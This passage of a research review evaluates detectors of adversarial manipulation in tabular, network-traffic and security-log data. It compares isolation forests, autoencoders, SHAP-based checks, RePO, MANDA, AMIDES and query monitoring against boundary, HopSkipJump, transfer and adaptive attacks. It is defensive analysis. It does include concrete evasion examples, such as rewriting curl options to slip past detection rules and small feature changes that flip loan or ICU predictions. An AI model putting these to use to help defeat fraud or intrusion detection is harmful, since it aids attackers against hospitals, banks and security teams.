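The seven attacks targeted four kinds of tree-based model: XGBoost, LightGBM, gradient boosting and random forests. Two attacks, boundary and HopSkipJump, query the target, and the other five are transfer attacks. One transfer attack picks the features to change at random, and the other four start with the features that are most important in a model the attacker has trained. The detectors received only altered records that the target had misclassified.

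Each class had its own false alarm rate, between 0.07% and 4.99%. For intensive care, the rates were 3.06% for survivors and 3.58% for patients who died. The detection rates were as follows:

| Data | Attack | Isolation forest | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | Boundary | 95–97% | 50–78% |
| Intensive care | HopSkipJump | 20–30% | Rarely above 10–15% |
| Intensive care | Transfer, random features | 50–65% | Low |
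| Intensive care | Transfer, important features | Under 30% | Under 30% |
| Twitter | Boundary | 100% | 50% |
| Twitter | HopSkipJump | About 50% or less | About 50% or less |
| Twitter | Transfer, random features | 14–29% | 20–40% |
| Twitter | Transfer, important features | 0–20% | 0–25% |
| Video | Boundary | At most 20–25% | Lower |
| Video | All transfer attacks | Near 0% | Near 0% |

The boundary attack was easy to detect on two datasets because it moved records a long way. The number of changed features doesn't explain the result, since both query attacks changed about 103 features in a typical Twitter record, while the transfer attacks changed about 7.

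A defender also needs to know how many attacks deceive the model. If an attacker tried to alter 1,000 intensive-care records, the boundary attack would deceive the model with nearly all of them, but only about 30 to 50 would also get past the isolation forest. With HopSkipJump, roughly 700 to 800 would do both. Transfer attacks guided by feature importance deceived the models with only 16% to 49% of records, but more than 70% of those went undetected, so at least 110 to 340 of the 1,000 would do both.

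### Why a small change can still stand out

The autoencoder flagged some records from transfer attacks that made very small changes, as measured by $L_2$. Like most reviewers, it doesn't have the original record, so it measures how well the altered one fits among the genuine records of its new class.

Suppose survivors have an average lactate level of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and patients who die have an average of 5.0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. An attacker lowers a dying patient's level from 3.2 to 2.9, and the model now predicts survival. The new level is only 1.4 standard deviations from the average of patients who die, but 2.8 from the average of survivors. The record still looks unusual for a survivor because the attacker made only a small change to a value that was even more unusual. Hiding it would require a larger change.

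For the same reason, the detector may raise false alarms on unaltered records. When a model wrongly predicts that a dying patient will survive, the detector compares that patient with survivors. The intensive-care models were only 77% to 80% accurate, so such cases are common. If Itzhakev and colleagues sorted the unaltered validation records by their true class, as their description suggests, their false alarm rates don't account for this problem.

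The researchers also removed outliers from the data before the tests. A hospital can't remove its unusual patients, so it would probably get more false alarms. When several columns had a correlation above 90%, the researchers kept only one of them. This may have made detection harder, because a manipulated value could no longer be inconsistent with the columns most closely correlated with it.

Isolation forests also did poorly in a second test on different data. In *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS*, Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues (2025) ran four transfer attacks on records from electric-vehicle charging stations and on sensor readings from a simulated clean room. They report the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct and is 1 for a perfect detector. The isolation forest scored 0.33 to 0.34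 on the charging data and 0.40 to 0.42 on the sensor data. A network that rebuilds records, similar to an autoencoder, scored 0.35 to 0.36 on the charging data and 0.28 on the sensor data. The study used one isolation forest for all unmanipulated records, so it doesn't show how well a class-specific one would have done.

Another method, feature squeezing, simplifies a record, for instance by rounding its values, and checks whether the model's answer changes much. Rounding should undo an alteration that only just moves a record across the decision boundary, but it can also change the model's answer for a genuine record near the boundary. In the tests, the scores ranged from 0 to 0.79 depending on the model and the type of simplification, and most were below 0.3.

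### What the SHAP values revealed

Itzhakev and colleagues ran the SHAP check twice, once with limits from all honest records and once with limits from the predicted class. These are some of the 84 combinations of data, model and attack:

| Data and model | Attack | All honest records | Predicted class only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video, random forest | HopSkipJump | 0% | 87.6% |
| Video, random forest | Boundary | 0% | 66.6% |
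| Twitter, XGBoost | HopSkipJump | 6.6% | 67.6% |
| Intensive care, gradient boosting | Boundary | 8.4% | 29.0% |
| Intensive care, random forest | HopSkipJump | 0% | 0.2% |
| Video, random forest | Transfer, guided by gradient boosting | 17.0% | 0% |
| Twitter, gradient boosting | Transfer, guided by LightGBM | 100% | 81.2% |

The class-specific check caught more manipulated records in 69 of the combinations, the same number in 6 and fewer in 9. It mostly failed on the intensive-care data, where its detection rate was below 10% in 23 of 28 combinations and 29.0% at best.

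The nine cases in which the general check did better are odd. The general limits are the lowest and highest values among all honest records, so they can't be narrower than the limits for a single class. Any record outside the general limits should therefore also be outside the class limits, and the class-specific check should never catch fewer records. Either the two checks differed in some other way, or some of the numbers are wrong. Itzhakev and colleagues describe the class-specific check as consistently better and don't discuss these cases.

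The same reasoning applies to honest records. Narrower limits catch more manipulated records, but they can also flag more honest ones, and the SHAP results come without a false alarm rate. A rough calculation shows that this could matter. If a class has $n$ honest training records and a new honest record comes from the same source, the chance that one of its $M$ features falls outside the limits is at most $2/(n+1)$. The expected number of such features is therefore at most

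$$\frac{2M}{n+1}.$$

The Twitter training data contained about 408 hateful users and 115 features, which gives 0.56 features per honest record. For the patients who died, with about 5,900 training records and 74 features, it gives only 0.025. The check may therefore raise many false alarms on the Twitter data and few on the hospital data, where it also caught little. (The calculation assumes that the model treats new records like its training records, which is not quite true of decision trees.)

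Some of the high detection rates also come from very few records. For the transfer attack with random features on the Twitter random forest, the reported rate of 100% covers only the five or so records that the model misclassified.

Still, the SHAP check found some records that the other methods missed. On the video data, a transfer attack guided by XGBoost produced records that the gradient boosting model misclassified and that the isolation forest and the autoencoder rarely flagged. The SHAP check caught 90.3% of them, and nearly as many with the general limits. But in the boundary attack on the Twitter XGBoost model, the isolation forest caught every record and the SHAP check caught only 26.4%. A defender who used both methods would catch more manipulated records but would also get both sets of false alarms.

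### Rebuilding network traffic from a part of it

The autoencoder in these tests had one hidden layer of 64 neurons. This layer compresses the 115 Twitter features, but a video record has only 23 features, so the network could copy almost anything, including altered records. This may be one reason it found so little in the video data, although the isolation forest wasn't much better there.

Hashemi and Keller (2020), in *Enhancing Robustness Against Adversarial Examples in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, had described this weakness in autoencoders that look for malicious traffic. A large enough network may learn to rebuild malicious traffic as accurately as harmless traffic. Their method, called RePO, makes the task harder by hiding most of the record:

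1. Set a random 75% of the record's values to zero.
2. Let an autoencoder that has learned from harmless traffic rebuild the complete record, including the hidden values.
3. Average the squared errors over all $M$ features:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \left(F(x \odot r)_j - x_j\right)^2.$$

Here $F$ is the autoencoder, and $r$ is the mask, a random list of zeros and ones that sets which values stay visible. By chance, a mask can hide so much that even harmless traffic gets a high score. An improved version, RePO+, therefore scores each record with 100 masks, divides the scores into five groups, and adds up the lowest score from each group.

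The masks should also hinder an attacker. If only a few values are false, many of the masks will hide them, and the autoencoder then works from the true values. Attackers also can't predict the exact score, because the defender's masks differ from those in the attackers' copy of the detector.

Hashemi and Keller trained RePO on one day of harmless traffic from CIC-IDS2017 and tested it on the other four days. RePO+ looks for malicious traffic in general, not specifically for alterations, so the test measures how much altered malicious traffic it still catches. The attacker had a complete copy of the detector and could delay packets, split them or insert fake ones. The table gives average detection rates over the 11 kinds of attack, alongside those of three older detectors.

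| Input | Detector | Unaltered, 1% false alarms | Altered, 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packets | RePO+ | 34.8% | 62.1% |
| Packets | Kitsune, better version | 5.7% | 16.6% |
| Flows | RePO+ | 25.5% | 47.0% |
| Flows | BiGAN | 15.1% | 35.7% |
| Flows | DAGMM | 4.9% | 35.2% |

The last column looks better only because the detectors ran at a 10% false alarm rate instead of 1%. Hashemi and Keller chose the higher rate because at 1% the older detectors caught so little malicious traffic that an attacker would not need to disguise it. At 10%, the alterations lowered RePO+'s detection rate on packets by 2.4 percentage points and Kitsune's by 26.7. This is good evidence that the masks helped against this attack, but it doesn't show how well the detectors would catch altered traffic at a false alarm rate a security team could tolerate. On the test data, a 10% rate would mean about 174,000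 false alarms in four days.

*GADoT* (2022), a paper on a different defence, mentions the finding that RePO was more robust than Kitsune. No one seems to have independently repeated the experiment.

A newer pair of detectors scored much higher, for reasons that have a lot to do with the test. Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, defend against an attack called PANDA. PANDA turns 235 packets into a black-and-white image, with one row per packet and one column per bit, and uses FGSM to alter the 32 columns that hold the time between packets. An autoencoder rebuilds the image, and one of the detectors calculates the share of the error that lies in those columns:

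$$S = \frac{E_{\text{timing}}}{E_{\text{total}}}.$$

If the error were spread evenly, $S$ would be 32/235, or 0.136. The detector raises an alarm at 0.16. It caught 38,947 of 39,058 altered images and wrongly flagged 2 of 39,058 clean ones. But for a smart light bulb, it caught only 28% of the altered images from one kind of attack and 24% from another.

These images don't correspond to real traffic. FGSM shifted each timing bit from 0 or 1 to 0.5, unless the change would have taken it outside the permitted range, in which case the bit stayed the same. A real bit can't be 0.5, so a simple rule check would find the alteration. When Bunzel and Siwakoti converted the images back into packets, they had to round the times to whole microseconds and keep them in order. This largely undid the attack, and the original detector rated the traffic almost as suspicious as before. Their other detector,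 which looks only at the timing of such converted packets, caught 1,323 of 1,342 altered samples with one false alarm, but the intrusion detector would probably have caught much of that traffic anyway. Both detectors look only at timing because PANDA changes nothing else, so an attacker who altered other fields might evade them.

### Watching the stream of queries

A defender can also look for the queries an attacker makes while searching for a successful alteration, instead of looking for the altered record. Itzhakev and colleagues counted the queries each attack sent to the target per altered record. The ranges cover the averages for the four models.

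| Data | Boundary | HopSkipJump | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 275–310 | About 120,000 | 1 |
| Intensive care | 902–3,532 | 119,000–122,000 | 1 |
| Video | 57,600–60,200 | 16,300–118,400 | 1 |

On the Twitter and hospital data, the isolation forest catches nearly all the records produced by the boundary attack, which needs relatively few queries. HopSkipJump's records are harder to recognise, but its 120,000 queries are hard to overlook. An attacker could stop earlier; *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019), which introduced the method for images, tested it with limits of 2,000, 10,000 and 50,000 queries. However, stopping early would leave the altered record further from the original, which might make it easier to detect.

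A simple limit on the number of queries per customer would stop the longest searches. Shorter ones call for a closer look at the queries themselves. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a method for images that uses the fact that an attacker's queries resemble one another:

1. Save each user's recent queries in a compressed form that places similar images close together.
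2. For every new query, find the $k$ most similar earlier ones and calculate the average distance to them.
3. If the average is below a threshold, treat the query as part of an attack and close the account.

A loan applicant might try monthly incomes of 3,000 and 3,100 euros and then enter 3,050. With $k = 2$, the average distance to the earlier entries is 50 euros. Different applicants would usually differ in many fields at once. Chen, Carlini and Wagner set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the training images if they arrived in random order. They measure an attack's success by how many accounts it uses, since an attacker can open a new account after each detection.

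Attackers with many accounts are the main problem for this design. *Blacklight* (2020) reports that the design detects only a small share of an attack's queries, partly because it clears its memory after each detection. Blacklight instead uses short digital fingerprints to compare every query with those of all users. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) links similar queries in a graph, so that a slow attack hidden among ordinary queries still forms a recognisable cluster.

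Detecting attacks by the similarity of queries alone leads to false alarms, because honest users can also send similar queries. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, give the example of a surveillance camera whose images hardly change. They add a second test, which checks whether the model's scores depend on one another over time. Scores from an attack do, because the attacker bases each query on earlier answers, while the small variations between camera images should be independent. With both tests, the method detected up to 100% of attack sequences with at most 6% false alarms. For earlier methods, Lee and colleagues report 97% and 42%.

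The second test may work less well on patient records. A hospital that recalculates a patient's risk every hour sends the model a series of nearly identical rows, and the scores rise or fall gradually as the patient's condition changes. These legitimate queries have both features that the method treats as signs of an attack. A hospital could avoid many false alarms by grouping the queries by patient and checking whether new measurements explain the changes, but that would be a different test from the one for images.

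Experience with malware also suggests that these methods don't transfer easily. Rashid and Such (2023), in *MalProtect*, found that earlier query monitors were much less effective for malware, because attackers alter programs differently from how they alter images. Their system combines several warning signs and reduced the success of query attacks on Android and Windows malware detectors by more than 80%.

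For network traffic, *Deep Neural Mobile Networking* (2020) proposes three defences: query monitoring, voting between several models, and training on altered traffic. Few attackers could carry out a query attack on an intrusion detector, though, because only the defender's staff see its alarms. Query monitoring is more useful for loan applications, payments and insurance claims, where the applicant or customer gets an answer.

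A transfer attack leaves no sequence of queries to detect. If feature importance guides the attack, the altered record often passes the anomaly detectors too. The main thing the attacker needs is data. In the intensive-care test, the attacker had 62,848 records with the same columns as the hospital's, as many as the hospital had used to train its own model.

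## Can a second model be trained to recognise manipulation?

An anomaly detector needs only honest records. A defender can also attack their own model, keep the altered records, and train a second model to tell them apart from honest ones. The second model then has more to learn from, but only about attacks the defender already knows. (Most researchers use such records to retrain the original model instead. Dyrmishi and colleagues found adversarial training in 18 of the studies they reviewed, more than any other defence.)

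### SHAP values from patient records

In *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, Watson and Al Moubayed (2021) built what they describe as the first effective detector of adversarial attacks on health records. The detector takes a record's SHAP values as input, because the researchers expected these values to look unusual after an attack, even if the attacker had changed very little.

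The attacked model, Retain, predicted death in the MIMIC-III intensive-care data with 81% accuracy, and high blood pressure in the Henan-Renmin data (110,300 patients with 62 features each) with 73% accuracy. The LAVA attack lowered these figures to 43% and 44%. The main detector was a small neural network trained on the SHAP values of unaltered and manipulated records. Two variants used autoencoders trained to rebuild the SHAP values of unaltered records only. The researchers compared these with an older method, kernel density, which measures how close a record is to unaltered ones in the model's last hidden layer.

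| Detector | Use of manipulated records | MIMIC-III | Henan-Renmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network on SHAP values | Learns from their SHAP values | 77% | 81% |
| Autoencoder | Sets the alarm threshold | 65% | 53% |
| Variational autoencoder | Sets the alarm threshold | 66% | 53% |
| Kernel density | Sets the alarm threshold | 67% | 67% |

The autoencoders did worse than the older method, and on the Henan-Renmin data they were hardly better than guessing. They still depended partly on manipulated records, because a further classifier needed both manipulated and unmanipulated examples to decide which reconstruction errors were suspicious. The title's "attack-agnostic" refers to the autoencoders, but the 77% in the abstract is for the network trained on LAVA's output.

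A single autoencoder had to cover all unmanipulated patient records, which may have made its task harder. Ko and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations*, trained a separate autoencoder for each class the model can predict, using no manipulated inputs. At a standard attack strength, their average AUC was between 0.958 and 0.994. But their inputs were handwritten digits, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on patient records.

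We can't tell much from an accuracy of 77% about how useful a detector would be on a ward, because accuracy combines the detection rate with the false alarm rate. If half of the test records were manipulated, a detector could score 77% by catching 54% of them with no false alarms, or by catching all of them and flagging 46% of the genuine records. Suppose someone has manipulated 10 of a hospital's 1,000 records. A program that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate. A detector that is right 77% of the time, for manipulated and genuine records alike, would flag about 8 of the 10, along with 228 genuine records, so roughly one alarm in 30 would be correct.

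The meaning of an alarm is also unclear. Watson and Al Moubayed define the suspicious class in one place as the manipulated records, but in another they also include unaltered records that the model misclassifies. Retain misclassifies 19% of the unaltered MIMIC-III records. A doctor might well want to know about those errors, but they are not evidence of tampering.

### Comparing a record with similar past cases

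A more recent detector uses a substitute model in place of SHAP values. *Adversarial Attacks Detection Method for Tabular Data* (Wawrowski, Biczyk and colleagues, 2025) builds the substitute from 2,500 small sets of columns, each nearly enough to determine the original model's answer. For loans, one set might be the income band and the credit history. Two applications count as similar if they have the same values in at least one set.

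The detector calculates several measures from the substitute and the similar cases. Two of them are enough to understand the method. The uncertainty $U$ is low when the substitute strongly favours one answer, and the agreement $C$ compares the original model's answer with what actually happened in similar cases:

$$U = -\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{l} q_i \log q_i}{\log l}, \qquad C = \frac{\text{similar cases whose true outcome matches the model's answer}}{\text{all similar cases}}.$$

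Here $q_i$ is the substitute's probability for class $i$, and $l$ is the number of classes. From their results, Wawrowski and colleagues derive the rule that $U < 0.23$ together with $C < 0.35$ indicates an attack. With two classes, $U$ is below 0.23 only if the substitute is more than 96% sure. The following invented loan applications each have 20 similar past cases, and the original model accepts all four:

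| Application | Substitute's probability of repayment | $U$ | Similar borrowers who repaid | $C$ | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, clearly good | 97% | 0.19 | 19 | 0.95 | No |
| Honest, borderline | 60% | 0.97 | 11 | 0.55 | No |
| Altered, clearly bad | 3% | 0.19 | 1 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Altered, borderline | 40% | 0.97 | 6 | 0.30 | No |

In the third row, the substitute predicts with high confidence that the applicant will default, and similar borrowers did default, but the original model accepts the application, so something has evidently misled it. The fourth applicant was already close to the decision boundary and needed only a small lie, such as 100 euros of extra income. The substitute's prediction is uncertain in this case, so the rule doesn't apply. An honest record that the original model gets wrong can also trigger the rule. Wawrowski and colleagues write that ordinary errors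 rarely produce this combination, but they give no false alarm rate for the rule.

The experiment didn't test single applications. The detector's input was 59 numbers that summarise a whole dataset, and its answer was whether someone had attacked that dataset. The headline result, a balanced accuracy of at least 0.94, therefore doesn't describe how well the method finds one altered record. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of attacked and clean datasets that the detector classifies correctly.)

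The thresholds in the rule presumably apply to averages as well. If agreement averages 0.9 for honest records and 0.1 for altered ones, the dataset's average falls below 0.35 only when more than two thirds of its records are altered. One fraudster among a bank's thousands of applicants would barely change that average.

Wawrowski and colleagues used 22 public datasets, four kinds of model and seven attacks. Few of the datasets resemble financial, patient or security data. They include customer churn and breast cancer measurements, but also handwritten digits and robot sensors, and none contains payments or network traffic. Counting one clean version of each dataset per model, there were at most 704 cases to judge, 88 of them clean. The attacks were also severe, lowering the attacked model's balanced accuracy by a median of about 0.7. One of the seven was random noise, so the detector was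 partly learning to recognise damaged data, whatever the cause.

The most useful of the 59 inputs was the balanced accuracy of the monitored model. A bank can't calculate that until it knows who has repaid. Wawrowski and colleagues saw the problem and trained the detectors again without this input:

| Test | XGBoost: with / without | Random forest: with / without |
|---|---|---|
| Random tenth of the cases | 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.94 / 0.95 |
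| Dataset absent from training | 0.96 / 0.92 | 0.95 / 0.86 |
| Kind of model absent from training | 0.96 / 0.89 | 0.94 / 0.93 |

A company that installs the detector has its own data, so the middle row is closest to its situation. The random forest's 0.86 comes from a detection rate of 97% and a calculated false alarm rate of about 25%. Even these results depend on true outcomes, because several of the remaining inputs compare the correct label of each new record with its similar cases, including the input the random forest relied on most after the model's accuracy. The two measures in the rule don't need the new record's label, so a bank could calculate them on the day an application arrives. A test using only those two measures, on single records, would be more informative than the headline result.

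### Two tests for network traffic

MANDA (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a detector for network traffic, judges records one at a time. It is based on two expectations about a malicious flow that someone has altered to look harmless. The flow should still lie near other malicious flows, and it should be close to the model's decision boundary, because attackers keep their changes small.

The first test resembles the substitute-model rule. A separate model spreads the labels of known flows to the flows around them, and gives each new flow a pair of probabilities $p$, one for "malicious" and one for "harmless". The intrusion detector gives its own pair, $q$. The first suspicion score is

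$$s_1 = \|p\| + \|q\| - \|p + q\|.$$

If the neighbours give $p = (0.9, 0.1)$ and the intrusion detector outputs $q = (0.8, 0.2)$, the score is 0.004. If the detector outputs $(0.2, 0.8)$ instead, the score is 0.31. The score reaches its maximum of 0.59 when the two models assign probability 1 to different classes.

The second test adds small random changes to the flow many times and records the intrusion detector's answers as probability vectors. The score $s_2$ is the average length of these vectors minus the length of their average. It is close to zero if the answers stay the same, and 0.29 if the detector is certain the flow is malicious half the time and certain it is harmless the other half. This test is meant for borderline flows, where the neighbours don't clearly belong to either class and the first test finds no contradiction. MANDA combines both scores with a logistic regression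 trained on clean and manipulated flows.

The main experiment used NSL-KDD, an old collection of network traffic, and a small neural network that separates denial-of-service attacks from normal connections. The attacker could change only numeric features that don't affect what the traffic does, by at most 5% of each feature's range, and had to keep related features consistent. These were the detection rates at a false alarm rate of 5%:

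| Detector | FGSM | BIM | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test alone | 94.0% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Second test alone | 17.3% | 27.9% | 71.0% |
| Both (MANDA) | 92.9% | 98.0% | 95.9% |
| Artifact | 12.6% | 14.8% | 28.1% |

Artifact is an older detector that combines kernel density with a measure of the model's uncertainty. The first test alone achieved the 98.41% detection rate that the abstract reports for MANDA, and it beat the combination against all three attacks at this false alarm rate. The second test did best against Carlini and Wagner's attack, probably because that attack's small changes leave a flow near the boundary.

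Combining the tests helped more on CIC-IDS2017, where the intrusion detector also had to name the type of attack. When set to catch 95% of manipulated flows, MANDA had a false alarm rate of 2.5% to 7.0%, compared with 3.8% to 9.4% for the first test alone and up to 83% for the second alone. Wang and colleagues explain that some classes lie much further apart than others, so random changes of one fixed size are too large for some boundaries and too small for others.

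### Learning from detection rules

Many security teams rely mainly on expert-written rules, rather than a machine-learning model, to search logged events for known signs of an attack. Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *You Cannot Escape Me*, studied 292 public rules for newly started Windows programs and found that an attacker could completely evade 110 of them and partly evade another 19. Detecting events altered for this purpose is nearly the same problem as detecting adversarial inputs, although strictly they aren't adversarial inputs because they evade a fixed rule instead of a model. The experiment is also much closer to real use than the others in this section.

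A rule might look for the download program curl together with the option "-O". The option's long form, "--remote-name", does the same thing but doesn't match the rule. Attackers can also reorder options, leave out unnecessary characters or insert ones that the system ignores. Listing every variant in the rule would be impractical.

The detector, AMIDES, runs alongside the ordinary rules and looks for events that resemble a rule without matching it:

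1. Take the words that each rule searches for, and label them malicious.
2. Take the command lines of past honest events from the same organisation, and label them harmless.
3. Remove quotation marks and similar characters, split each text into words, and drop long numbers and identifiers. Give rare words a higher weight than common ones.
4. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups, and apply it to new events.

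The training data contains no evasions. In the curl example, the rewritten command still contains the word "curl". That word counts heavily towards an alert if honest users seldom run curl, but the command is harder to distinguish from administrators' work if they use curl every day.

Uetz and colleagues trained AMIDES on two weeks of events from an organisation with more than 50,000 users and tested it on the next two weeks, adding 512 evasions they wrote by hand. AMIDES caught 358 of them (70%) and raised no false alerts among 74.4 million benign events. A more sensitive setting would have caught 75%, but only about one alert in ten would have been correct.

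The absence of false alerts may be partly due to the limited range of software on the machines that produced the events. They ran a remote-controlled browser and a few related applications, such as PDF viewers, and only 266 different program files appeared in four weeks. Software developers or system administrators would produce far more varied commands, some of which might resemble the rules.

Uetz and colleagues trained a second version on commands that trigger the rules, to find out whether real attack events would have been better training material. It also caught 70% without false alerts. Writing such commands for every rule takes a lot of work, whereas the rules already exist and a large community keeps them up to date.

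AMIDES also lists the ten rules that an event most likely evaded. For 95% of the evasions it caught, the list included the correct rule, and for 63% the correct rule ranked first. An analyst can use the list to see what the evaded rule was meant to detect. The other detectors in this section offer less of this help, and a suspicion score alone would give a doctor or a loan officer little to check.

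*Automated Rule Mutation for Emerging Attack Variants using Infrastructure-Aware Technique Proximity* (2026) uses language models to write additional rules for likely variants of an attack. Uetz and colleagues had objected to generated rules because nothing adjusts them to the organisation's normal activity, so they may cause too many false alerts. The newer method partly addresses this by considering only variants that are possible on the organisation's systems. Researchers have also begun to test new rules against evasion from the start, as in *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026), which rewrites attacks in 11 ways.

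### Attacks missing from the training data

Watson and Al Moubayed tested their detectors on an unfamiliar attack, but only with chest X-rays. They trained each detector on images altered by one attack and tested it on images altered by the other.

| Detector | Same attack | Trained on PGD, tested on Carlini and Wagner | Trained on Carlini and Wagner, tested on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network on SHAP values | 99–100% | 58% | 46% |
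| Convolutional network on SHAP values | 100% | 55% | 65% |
| Autoencoder | 79% | 77% | 79% |
| Variational autoencoder | 85–88% | 86% | 88% |
| Kernel density | 83–84% | 72% | 66% |

The network detected a familiar attack almost perfectly but performed close to chance on an unfamiliar one. It had learned how PGD or Carlini and Wagner's attack changes SHAP values, much as the credit model trained on FGSM had learned to recognise FGSM. The autoencoders performed almost as well on unfamiliar attacks as on familiar ones, probably because manipulated images were used only to help set their threshold, so they had little opportunity to specialise in one attack.

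The results are discouraging for patient records. Only one detector recognised the LAVA attack on these records reasonably well, and detectors of its type failed on unfamiliar X-ray attacks. The type that coped with those X-ray attacks did poorly on patient records. Nobody tested either type on records altered by a different attack, such as MedAttacker.

The substitute-model detector appears to do much better, but its tests seem not to have measured false alarms. When Wawrowski and colleagues left one attack out of the training data and tested on it, the balanced accuracy was 0.96 to 0.97, with or without the monitored model's accuracy as an input. Every alarm was correct and the balanced accuracy equals the detection rate exactly, which suggests that the tests contained no clean datasets. The reported miss rates of 8% to 10% also don't fit detection rates of 96% to 97%.

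The omitted attacks weren't entirely new either. BIM and PGD are almost the same method, so a detector trained without BIM had still learned from PGD. When Wawrowski and colleagues used their detectors to identify the attack, these two were among the pairs the detectors most often confused. Leaving out whole families of attacks would be a stricter test.

MANDA's first test has an advantage here because its threshold can be set using unaltered flows alone. But it assumes that an altered malicious flow stays near other malicious flows. Wang and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a flow that moved into the harmless group would no longer be an attack. That is true of some features but not all. For example, a thief can slow down a transfer until it looks like a nightly backup and still get the files.

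A newer attack, *NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026), targets this assumption. It selects features that depend little on the others and alters them with a diffusion model, which has learned to generate realistic data from noise. The altered flows are meant to resemble natural variation. Compared with older attacks, they lowered MANDA's AUC by up to 0.267 and Artifact's by up to 0.534. If MANDA's AUC started at 0.97, roughly its level in the original tests, it would fall to about 0.70. The attack edits features rather than packets, so some of these flows may be impossible to produce.

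In *Detection of on-manifold adversarial attacks via latent space transformation*, Al-Fawa'reh, Abu-khalaf and colleagues present a detector for manipulations that stay close to normal data. It transforms the model's internal representation of a record and measures how the entropy changes. They report better results than existing defences on two intrusion datasets.

Other researchers still train detectors on as many known attacks as possible. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) combines several models that sort network traffic into normal, malicious and manipulated, and uses another model to identify the attack. Across eight attacks, the average share of manipulated flows that passed as normal fell from 41% to 3%. Alatawi warns that such training may work mainly against attacks similar to those in the training data.

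All 512 evasions in the AMIDES test were new to the detector, which makes its 70% result stronger evidence of generalisation than most of the higher figures above. But the evasions were new versions of attacks for which a rule already existed. Uetz and colleagues say that AMIDES isn't meant to find completely new types of attack, and it can't find an attack that leaves no trace in the logged events. When an attacker hides malicious code inside a harmless program that is already running, for instance, the log may contain no suspicious command for AMIDES to compare with its rules.

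## Do the detectors hold against an informed attacker and at real alert volumes?

Most of the detection rates given so far come from tests in which the attacker tried to deceive only the model. An adaptive attacker knows about the detector and designs the alteration to evade it too.

Evading a detector can take little extra effort. The rule from *Adversarial Attacks Detection Method for Tabular Data* raises an alarm only when the substitute model is very confident in its prediction ($U < 0.23$). In the earlier example, it caught a clearly bad loan application for which the substitute predicted a 3% chance of repayment. If the applicant makes one more change that raises this chance to 4%, $U$ rises to 0.24 and there is no alarm. The full detector uses many more measures and would be harder to evade, but its developers tested it only against attackers who did not try to evade it, which they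 list among the study's limitations.

Attackers may also know only part of the defence. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish attackers who don't know that a detector exists, attackers who know its type and how the defender trained it, and attackers who know everything, including its parameters. *TAD* (2022), which proposes a detector for altered network traffic, considers only the first kind. It argues that attackers can guess which intrusion detector a company uses, because most companies use well-known methods, but can't guess which defence protects it, because nobody agrees on the best one. That may be true of many attackers today, but they could guess more easily if one of these defences became popular.

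### Ten detectors for images

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors of adversarial images from seven papers. When a detector was a separate neural network, they combined it with the original model into a single classifier with one extra class, "manipulated". They then ran their usual attack on this classifier, aiming for any class except "manipulated".

One of these detectors was trained on altered and unaltered handwritten digits. It caught 98% of altered digits when the attacker ignored it but none when the attacker planned for it. To evade it, the attacker only had to increase the average $L_2$ distance of the alterations from 2.05 to 2.31. Of the ten detectors, five gave no protection against an informed attacker, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

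The detector that held out best runs the model many times with random parts switched off and raises an alarm if the answers vary too much. It looked fairly robust after Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack, when it still caught 60% of the altered images. They then changed the attack to fool several random versions of the model at once, and 98% of the altered images passed. The alterations had to be nearly twice as large for digits and about five times as large for small colour photographs, where they were still invisible.

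Two detectors in the network tests resemble detectors that have already been defeated. MANDA's second test measures variation with almost the same formula as the random method, but it randomly changes the flow instead of the model. Artifact, the older detector in that comparison, combines the random method with kernel density, which worked well on digits but was useless on photographs. RePO also relies on randomness. It did well against a fully informed attacker, but that result would be more convincing if other researchers had also tried to break it.

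Keeping the parameters secret didn't help much. When the attacker had only a copy of the random detector trained on different data, 90% of the altered digits that fooled the copy also got past the real one. Making the changes 15% larger raised that to 98%.

### Is detection easier than classification?

Many researchers turned to detection because it seemed easier than building a model that classifies altered inputs correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that it isn't much easier. Suppose a model and its detector together withstand every alteration up to a distance $\epsilon$, meaning that they classify the original record correctly and either flag each altered version or classify it correctly. They can then serve as a classifier that needs no alarms and withstands every alteration up to $\epsilon/2$:

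1. Give the record to the model and detector. If the detector doesn't flag it, use the model's answer.
2. If the detector flags it, search all records within $\epsilon/2$ for one that it doesn't flag, and use the model's answer for that record.

Take a system that withstands changes of up to 400 euros in monthly income. An applicant who earns 2,950 euros, and whom the model would rightly refuse, claims to earn 3,150, and the detector flags the application. The new classifier searches incomes from 2,950 to 3,350 euros for one without an alarm. At least one exists, because the detector doesn't flag the true income. Any other income it might find is at most 400 euros from the true one, so the model's answer for it is also correct. In general, if $x$ is the original record, $\hat{x}$ the altered one and $x'$ the one found by the search, then

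$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon.$$

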